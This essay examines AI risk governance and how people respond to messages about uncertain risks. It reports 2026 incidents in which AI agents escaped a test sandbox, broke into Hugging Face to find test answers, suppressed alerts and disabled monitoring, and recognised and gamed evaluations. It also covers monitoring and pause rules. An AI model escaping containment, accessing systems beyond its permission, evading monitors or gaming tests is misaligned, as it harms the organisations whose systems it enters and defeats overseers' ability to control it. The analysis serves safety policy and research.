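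All these commitments depend on the tests, which are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. If this behaviour cuts the chance of detecting the dangerous ability from 70% to 30%, the chance that a model has the ability when the tests find nothing rises from 7% to 15%.

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). It took this precaution without proof, but the precaution did not prevent what happened the following summer.

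### Did the incidents of 2026 change the standard?

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's lawsuit, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

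The damage was small compared with what the same abilities could do to a hospital or a power grid. People rarely get such an early sign before a disaster. NASA got a similar one in 1981, when gas leaked past the space shuttle's O-rings, and kept flying, whereas OpenAI stopped some of its work.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller ones had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Its reasons were the break-in and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, "may" have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classed as critical.

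OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra was that capable, but the announcement didn't say how much evidence of good behaviour would be enough to restart the large run. DuPont's promise about CFCs also didn't specify how much evidence it required.

Under the new monitoring rules, automated systems check for signs that a model is breaking out of its limits, and a serious alert goes to several teams of staff. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff therefore have to prove that continuing is safe, whereas the Challenger engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

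Such a rule will and should cause many unnecessary pauses. If a break-in does 200 times as much harm as a pause that would prevent it, pausing is worthwhile even when 99% of the alerts are false. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work requires. But the rule is useless if agents can silence the alert. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

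OpenAI paused training again in September after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns, the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). By November, its most advanced training had no live internet access, and a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

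These steps don't prove that the break-in caused OpenAI to change its standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said the new measures were not simply a reaction to it. Astra's abilities might have led to some of them anyway. But the pauses and the rewriting of OpenAI's main safety document came within weeks of the break-in, after years in which much of that document had described dangers that were still theoretical.

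Anthropic responded differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its own models had also breached real systems during tests, but argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. That may be true, but outsiders couldn't easily check it. Neither company stopped developing more advanced models.

### What would a safety case have to show?

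In September, OpenAI proposed a stricter standard for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on the most advanced models. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

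A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot reach the internet during training". The developer breaks this into smaller claims about the network, the monitoring and the staff who respond to alerts, and gives evidence for each one. A reviewer then looks for gaps. Unlike a commitment tied to a test result, a safety case requires the developer to justify going ahead even if no test has found a danger.

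The hardest part is often judging how the claims combine. Suppose a model has to get past three safeguards, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. If a model that can get past one can usually get past the others, the chance is closer to 1 in 10. Failure rates are also harder to estimate for AI safeguards than for a valve, which an engineer can test thousands of times, because the next AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

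OpenAI accepts this and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". Lack of certainty is not a good reason to reject them, since no aircraft has a proof of safety either. But a safety case needs a stated level of acceptable risk, and somebody other than the developer should decide whether the argument meets it. Otherwise a company under pressure to release a model can lower its own standard.

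### Law and promises

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to Boone, OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

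A court has yet to rule on these allegations, but the lawsuit shows how much outsiders depend on what companies choose to tell them. The complaint alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents in tests over 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. Some of the others may have been trivial, but nobody outside the company can judge that without the details, which the state says OpenAI refused to provide.

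The complaint also cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the company has made for nearly a decade. These warnings support the claim that the attack was foreseeable, but using them against OpenAI may lead other companies to say less about the dangers they foresee, unless the law requires them to disclose those dangers.

California relied on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance that are much older than modern AI. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count many more. California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and obey court orders on how it operates, which would matter far more.

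A lawsuit comes after the harm, and winning it may not fix the underlying problem. Bommasani and colleagues describe how a student named Robert Morris released a program in 1988 that spread out of control and infected 5% to 10% of all computers on the internet within a day. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses his program had exposed remained, even though researchers had warned about computer security since at least 1976.

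| Step | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses and 30-minute rule | OpenAI |
| Safety documentation before training | OpenAI |
| California's transparency law of 2025 | The state of California |
| California's lawsuit | A court, if the state wins |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission |

The laws in this table came before an agent broke into Hugging Face, and both the EU and California already required information from developers by then. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gave the European Commission the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models from August 2026.

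Other governments had asked for less proof before acting. Casper and colleagues counted in February 2025 that the EU had fully adopted nine of their 15 goals for producing evidence and partly adopted five more. China had fully adopted three and partly adopted six. The UK and the US federal government had each adopted only one, a public institute that studies AI risks. President Trump had just revoked an AI safety order issued by President Biden. That November, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a proposal to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

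Even the newer laws may not apply early enough in a model's development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU requirements, applies its risk assessments to released models and to only some of the models OpenAI uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing.

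## Which ways of presenting an uncertain risk change what people decide?

Several ways of presenting an uncertain risk change how people feel about it or what they say they would do. Researchers have rarely checked whether people then act differently, because most of the experiments end with a questionnaire. Someone can worry more about flooding without intending to buy insurance, or intend to buy it and never do so. They may also support a law on flood defences but do nothing to protect their own house.

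A message that informs people rather than persuades them should make them worry more about a risk they have underestimated and less about one they have exaggerated. Some people ignore rare disasters and others overpay for protection, so a message that makes everyone more worried will improve some decisions and make others worse.

### Longer periods

A 1% chance of a flood this year is easy to treat as zero. Over 30 years, the same annual risk adds up to about a 26% chance of at least one flood (1 − 0.99³⁰), which is much harder to ignore.

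Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein applied this idea to driving in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978). They estimated that one American car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 over 50 years, which raises the chances to about 1% for death and 33% for disabling injury.

Researchers gave 79 people, mostly students, risk figures for either a single trip or a lifetime of driving. In the single-trip group, 4 of 41 people (about 10%) expected to change how often they wore a seat belt. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear one more often. A law requiring seat belts or air bags had the support of 54% of the single-trip group and 78% of the lifetime group.

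We can't attribute the whole difference to the longer period, because each group also read an argument. The single-trip group read that wearing a seat belt was "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that it was "quite important". Nobody checked whether the participants wore seat belts afterwards. According to the 1985 article *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, Slovic and Norman Schwalm later made seat belt advertisements about lifetime risk. Several hundred volunteers watched them, but they too answered questionnaires.

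Research on insurance provides better evidence. In six experiments with real money at stake, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther found that people were more willing to protect themselves when the stated chance of a loss covered a longer period. The effect persisted when people chose repeatedly and saw the results. But homeowners have to keep paying premiums for decades, which a short experiment can't reproduce.

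Under the cost-loss rule, the longer period shouldn't change anybody's decision, because the time or money spent on the precaution adds up too. Fastening a seat belt 40,000 times, at five seconds each, takes about 56 hours, which is well worth it if it halves a 1% chance of being killed. But a precaution that isn't worthwhile for one year doesn't become worthwhile over 30, so an honest message about a 26% chance of flooding would also give the total price of 30 years' insurance.

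Stating a risk over a longer period also works only for dangers that recur. If there is a 10% chance that a chemical is harmful at all, using it for 30 years gives the harm more time to appear but doesn't raise that chance.

### Comparisons and wording

Most people can't tell whether a one in a million chance of an accident is worth worrying about, or how much more they should worry about one in 100,000. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people could tell which chemical plants were safer. They told people the probability of a serious accident at a plant, along with comparisons such as the risk of dying in a car accident.

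Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need a good deal of context to distinguish one low probability from another. In particular, they need to see it on the same scale as other risks they already have feelings about. A driver may have a sense of how dangerous an icy mountain road is compared with a dry motorway, and can use both to judge where the risk from a chemical plant falls on that scale.

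Comparisons can inform people, because they can make a risk seem smaller as well as larger. But judging that one plant is safer than another is very different from deciding to move house, and whoever chooses the comparison has a lot of influence. The 1985 article on Slovic's work notes that the chance of being killed on a single car trip, about one in 4 million, is lower than the chance of being killed in a year of mowing the lawn. This makes driving seem safer because it compares one trip with a whole year. Over a year of 800 trips, the risk from driving is about one in 5,000.

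The words used to describe a low probability can affect whether people think scientists agree. The UN's climate science panel calls an outcome "unlikely" if its probability is below 33%. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small possibility". People took the phrases to mean about the same probability, around 20%. But in one experiment with 481 British residents, 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility".

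"Unlikely" makes people think of reasons why something won't happen, while "a small possibility" makes them think of reasons why it might. But the choice of phrase doesn't reliably change how worried they are. It made no difference in an experiment with 802 people, although in another, with 873, people were more concerned about a temperature forecast that used "a small possibility".

Some evidence suggests that wording changes decisions. In a role-playing experiment by Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), people were less likely to skip needed precautions when the forecast used positive phrases. In a computer game described by Juanchich and Teigen, players told that a landslide was "unlikely" were less likely to evacuate than players told that it had "a small probability". Both phrases are accurate, so a communicator who wants to inform people should probably give the number as well.

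### "When" instead of "if"

Climate scientists usually forecast a range of outcomes for a fixed date, such as warming of 1.6 to 2.4°C by 2065. Ballard and Lewandowsky (2015), in *When, not if*, suspected that this encourages people to hope for the lower figure. They instead gave a range of dates for a fixed outcome, such as warming of at least 2°C at some time between 2054 and 2083. Both ranges come from the same graph, the temperatures by reading up from 2065 and the dates by reading across from 2°C.

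The 189 people in the analysis, who had all passed attention checks, saw four forecasts in one format or the other. Those who read about an uncertain date judged climate change more serious and supported government action against it more strongly. But the introduction to the usual format was about 270 words, compared with 120 for the new one, so people may have responded better because the text was shorter.

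Ballard and Lewandowsky later joined other researchers to repeat the test in two experiments, and neither reproduced the effect. In the first, reported in *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?* (Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2019), 513 Americans saw climate forecasts. The format had no significant effect on how certain or concerned they were, even among the most attentive participants. The second experiment asked 214 people about five invented diseases. On a nine-point scale, average concern was 5.78 when the date was uncertain and 5.73 when the outcome was uncertain.

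Neither experiment copied the original exactly. The first used two forecasts instead of four, and it found strong evidence against an effect on concern but only weak evidence against an effect on certainty. Even so, a format isn't much use to a government if shortening the introduction removes its effect. Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues recommend treating the two formats as equivalent.

The "only question is when" format would have a narrow use even if it worked, because it assumes that the harm will happen, which a person demanding proof disputes. It suits a trend that people already accept, such as rising sea levels. If there is a 70% chance that something will ever happen, a message that gives only a range of dates leaves out the 30% chance that it never will. An honest version would give the 70% first, then the likely dates if it does happen.

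A smaller change of wording may have a larger effect. King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) reports that Ozlem Tetik and David Faro compared phrases such as "water shortages within 20 years" and "water shortages by 2046". Stating the time left instead of the year made threats feel more urgent and increased support for action. Given what happened to "when, not if", this finding needs an independent replication. The two phrases contain the same information, so the extra urgency comes from persuasion. "Within 20 years" also goes out of date, so someone who reads it in 2036 may think the shortages are due by 2056.

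### Admitting uncertainty

Scientists and officials can admit what they don't know without losing much trust, provided that they say how uncertain they are, though they often fear otherwise. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) asked 1,122 people to read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or past global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

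On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two could easily have been chance. When van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments, the range did reduce trust in the number slightly, but it had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number much more and trust in the people a little.

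They then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw the same figure with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 people who answered questions afterwards, those who saw the range trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as those who didn't.

Unlike a warning about a possible disaster, unemployment statistics have a narrow range and give readers nothing to decide. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested wider ranges during the Covid-19 pandemic. More than 10,000 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw the range of 10% to 34%. Seeing the range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 points out of seven and had no clear effect on trust in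 the source. In a British study of 2,309 people, participants still trusted a forecast of daily deaths that ranged from 371 to 1,081.

An average effect on trust can hide opposite reactions to stated uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of people said a range made the source seem honest and competent, while 8% to 20% said it made the source seem dishonest or incompetent. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 experiments in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found no overall effect on trust. Most of those experiments used invented communicators, so they are weak evidence about how people respond to a government they already distrust.

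Disagreement between experts may do more harm than giving a range. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 48 experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* and found most of the harmful effects when experts disagreed, while ranges had neutral or positive effects. In an experiment about a medicine, reported in *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025), people rated the credibility of two sources at 49 out of 100 when the sources gave ambiguous information and 38 when they contradicted each other.

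But Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, did not find such a clear difference. Across 43 articles, both expert disagreement and technical uncertainty, the category that includes ranges, made people's attitudes slightly less favourable, and neither affected credibility. Someone reporting a real disagreement can't remove it, but they can say how many experts hold each view and what they disagree about.

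Governments can also recommend a precaution while admitting that experts disagree. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a Canadian study in which participants read that experts disagreed about an invented micro-organism in tap water. They trusted the government slightly more when it called the organism a potential risk and advised precautions.

Keeping people's trust doesn't mean they will act. The experiments in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* (2025), with 3,761 participants in all, raised trust in science, but the increase had no detectable effect on whether people intended to keep their distance from others, wash their hands, wear masks or get vaccinated.

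Admitting uncertainty can make people less willing to take a precaution. In the trials reported in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (2025), people read about research on whether wearing glasses protects against Covid-19. Those who were also told how uncertain the result was were less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge in cases. If the evidence for glasses is weak, people who become less keen on them have understood it, though a campaigner might call that a failure. Giving people numbers can also lead to better decisions, as it did in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment.

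### Answering a demand for complete certainty

Sometimes the best response to a demand for certainty is to explain why nobody could meet it. Researchers who study the rejection of well-established science call such a demand an impossible expectation. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (2023) lists it among five common techniques of science denial, along with fake experts, logical fallacies, cherry-picked data and conspiracy theories.

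In six experiments published in 2019, Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested two kinds of reply to arguments against vaccination. Participants read about dysomeria, an invented disease, and a recommended vaccine against it. They then followed a discussion in which someone argued against vaccination. An advocate for science either didn't respond, gave facts about vaccines, pointed out the flawed technique that person had used, or gave both replies.

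*A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* describes two ways to reply to an opponent who says that vaccines should be 100% safe. One addresses the facts by describing how safe vaccines generally are. The other addresses the opponent's technique by pointing out that the demand is impossible to meet, because no medical product is ever 100% safe.

Schmid and Betsch found that leaving an opponent of vaccination unanswered did the most damage to people's attitudes to vaccination and their intention to get vaccinated. Correcting the facts reduced the damage, as did exposing the opponent's misleading technique, and doing both was no better than doing one. Someone answering an unfamiliar claim can therefore point out that it sets an impossible expectation, without knowing every fact about the topic.

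The replies are meant for the audience. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020), which used the same invented disease, dysomeria, did not recruit committed opponents of vaccination because they are much less willing to change their minds. The experiments measured attitudes and intentions rather than actual vaccination, because the disease does not exist.

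These results are hardest to apply to a risk that scientists don't yet understand well. The evidence for approved vaccines is strong, and the opponent in the example wants certainty that a *precaution* is safe. Someone who wants proof of a future harm before acting may be demanding something equally impossible, but the evidence available to answer them is much weaker.

It is also easy to accuse someone unfairly of demanding certainty. Suppose a company has tested a new vaccine on 200 people, and a critic says this isn't enough to show that it is safe. A serious side effect that affects one person in 1,000 would have an 82% chance of not appearing in the trial. The company would be dodging a valid objection if it replied that no medicine is 100% safe. It would do better to say how many people it plans to test and what rate of side effects would stop it from selling the vaccine.

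### Writing yourself into the risk

Stories often move people more than statistics do. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), which combined earlier studies, found that stories increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on the circumstances. Most stories are about somebody else, but in two experiments reported in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote about their own lives with help from AI.

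Participants answered questions about their circumstances. The system used their answers to write the start of a story in which a particular event disrupted their life. They continued the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the system suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore. The designers told it not to describe what participants thought or felt, because early users had objected when it did.

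In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the event was a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, caused by cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894, it was a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read a story by an expert on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then answered questions about how close the risk felt to their own lives and which policies they supported.

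| Effect of co-writing, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations means that the average co-writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of the people who read a story. The average co-writer also supported satellite security more strongly than about 71% of readers, and science funding more strongly than about 56%.

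The risks felt closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, so this feeling alone can't explain why attitudes changed much more in one than in the other. Ashkinaze and colleagues think most people already had settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the other topic. In the first experiment, attitudes barely changed among people familiar with the subject, while those who knew little about it became somewhat more supportive.

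This is plausible, but the two experiments also measured attitudes differently. The first used only two questions, one of which was how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. A story about a funding cut has little bearing on that. The second used seven questions about importance, spending and voting, which were more likely to detect a change. Ashkinaze and colleagues found little support for other explanations, but they can't rule them out.

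Participants answered all the questions immediately after writing, so the effects may have faded within days. On some of the satellite questions, co-writers were more inclined to say they would vote against politicians who cut security spending, but nobody checked how they later voted. The experiments also tested the whole system at once, so it isn't clear how much the personal details, the AI's suggestions and the act of writing each contributed.

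One participant realised while describing an evening out that "a lot of what I use works on these systems", and others noticed that they relied on card and phone payments. But people can't learn how likely an attack is by imagining one. One participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and the 14-month wait made some people doubt the story about science funding. Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they thought less about the policy.

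Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that someone could use such a system to make an invented risk feel personal. Repeating the experiment with a danger that experts consider negligible would show how serious this problem is. If people felt just as close to that danger and wanted just as much money spent on it, the method would be making them more worried without helping them judge which risks are worth worrying about.

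## How do people respond to messages about AI risk and AI timelines?

Warnings about AI make people somewhat more worried, but telling them it will arrive sooner doesn't seem to make them want the government to do more. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace people in many jobs, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses, and that this AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth, a control group, saw no date.

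In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three groups who saw a forecast date were, taken together, more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group. But the forecasts didn't change their views on a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Earlier dates generally didn't worry people more than later ones.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that worry about losing jobs rose significantly only in the 2060 group. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that this was worry about the next ten years. That is odd, because a forecast of 2060 ought to be reassuring about that period. Menon and Zhang suspect that people found 2060 more believable than 2026, but they didn't test this, and the result could also be chance. If all three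 forecasts had the same real effect, and each had a 50% chance of producing a significant result, exactly one of them would do so about three times in eight.

The experiment is weak evidence about how people respond to warnings of catastrophe. Most people already have opinions about unemployment and welfare. Someone worried about their job can also save money or retrain, but these wouldn't protect them from an AI takeover, so people who fear one have more reason to want the government to act. The policies are different too, since a basic income wouldn't help keep an AI system under control.

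Menon and Zhang also gave each group a single year instead of a spread of probabilities, so we don't know how people would respond to "a 20% chance by 2039". In March 2024, a forecast of 2026 may have sounded absurd to people who had used only the chatbots of the time. A forecast of 2028 might be easier to believe today.

### Jobs and children beat extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

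The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups.

The study had no control group, so its ranking can't show whether any of the 18 messages made people more willing to sign a petition. Even the lowest-ranked theme may have done so, and the highest-ranked may not have. With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also greatly affect a theme's score. A single message about an AI therapist accounted for much of the mental health theme's poor score.

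Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They looked for messages that would get people to act, which is a different aim from helping them judge a risk accurately. They attribute the failure of extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and difficulty relating to something outside their own experience. Their test can't distinguish these explanations from a simpler one, that many people think extinction is unlikely.

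They hope that campaigns about jobs and children will also lead to measures against catastrophic risks, but their own focus groups give reason to doubt this. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. This fits Menon and Zhang's finding that concern rose but support for policies didn't.

Concern about near harms probably helps with distant ones under some policies but not others. A law requiring outside experts to test AI models could protect children from harmful chatbots and also reveal dangerous hacking abilities. An age limit for chatbots would only protect children. A campaigner who wins support by talking about children may therefore get only the age limit.

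The winning messages don't necessarily address people's greatest worries about AI either. In a ranking of 16 concerns that Travis M. reported for the website Clearer Thinking, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top. Only 2.4% of participants were more worried about AI's effects on themselves than on society. This is some evidence against the idea that people need a personal stake before they care, though people who worry about something may not sign a petition about it.

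### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

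The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms lower by 0.42 points out of ten, which was borderline statistically significant. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

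So a few headlines don't seem to crowd out readers' other worries, but they might still crowd out other work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to research funding and regulators' attention, and money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. The philosophical analysis *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also looks at politics and finds the claim of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. But both could have grown because AI became more important.

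Hoes and Gilardi focus on whether fear of distant AI risks reduces concern about immediate ones. Trippenbach and colleagues need evidence that a message about jobs or children makes people more concerned about catastrophe, but the article gives no estimate of that effect.

### An hour at Harvard

Longer warnings can change people's views, at least until the end of the session. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues paid people to read several pages about AI and answer questions before and after (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little or no effect. But they also gave excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks to 97 people, whose views of AI changed substantially. These people had to pass a reading test, so they read much more closely than someone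 scrolling past a headline.

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He talked for about 13 minutes, then responded to questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

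Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but because it is the 45th of 89 ranked answers, it can jump 20 points when just a few people move up one range.

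The talk mostly affected newcomers. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing.

This audience was very unusual. People had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with that title, and their median estimate was already 50% before the event began. AI researchers had a median of 5% when they answered a similar question in 2023 that didn't include the condition about companies going ahead unimpeded. The results cover only about half of the roughly 180 attendees, and some may have given higher answers because they had just listened to someone arguing for them. There was also no comparison group, and an hour with a persuasive sceptic might have moved newcomers just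 as far in the other direction.

The participants gave their own probabilities, but nobody told them one and measured their reaction. No published experiment seems to have told randomly assigned groups that the chance of an AI catastrophe was, say, 1%, 10% or 50%, and compared their responses. This would be a useful test of probability neglect. If the 1% group wanted nearly as much done as the 50% group, publishing better estimates would do little to change the public's demands.

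### After the summer of 2026

All of these experiments took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The best evidence about how that incident affects an argument comes from focus groups, reported in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) by the research firm Engagious. Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July, and tested revised messages on 13 and 20 August.

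In July, the messages said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed future risks as scaremongering.

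Some people want an observed case before they believe in a danger, and the incident gave them one they could accept without waiting for a disaster. But Engagious also changed other things between the rounds. In the August script, for example, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. The incident may account for most of the effect, but this comparison can't prove that. The report also gives no figures for the size of the effect, and Engagious was looking for arguments that would win support for regulation.

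The break-in showed that AI agents can escape a test and attack another company, but not that a future system will try to take over or that it would succeed. A message that moves straight from the Hugging Face break-in to extinction may persuade people of more than the incident supports.

In July, participants supported all six of the proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If that is generally true, campaigners may not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction to get support for incident reporting or safety testing. Conservatives in both rounds were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", which fits Campbell and Kay's finding that people resist acknowledging a problem when they dislike the solution.

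Polls taken after the incidents show a lot of concern, but they don't show that the incidents caused it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46% were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because "could potentially threaten" is a much lower bar than "cause the end of".

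Polls that repeat a question are more useful. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac's figure in September was 53%, so that view didn't visibly change over the summer. People may reasonably have decided that a break-in at a technology company had little to do with their daily lives.

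Concern about extinction from AI has grown since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. We can't tell from two polls three years apart how much of the change came after July.

People can also be concerned about something they don't expect to happen. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken shortly before the incidents, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Although the two polls asked different questions, many of the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll presumably think extinction is unlikely and worry about it anyway, without waiting for proof. But only 6% of voters in the poll Jain reports named AI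 as one of their two most important issues, so politicians had little reason to fear losing votes over it.

### The trial that nobody has run

No published trial seems to have tested a message for people who demand proof of AI risk before acting on it. The closest evidence is a poll question in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026). In that poll, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which puts the burden of proof on the developers.

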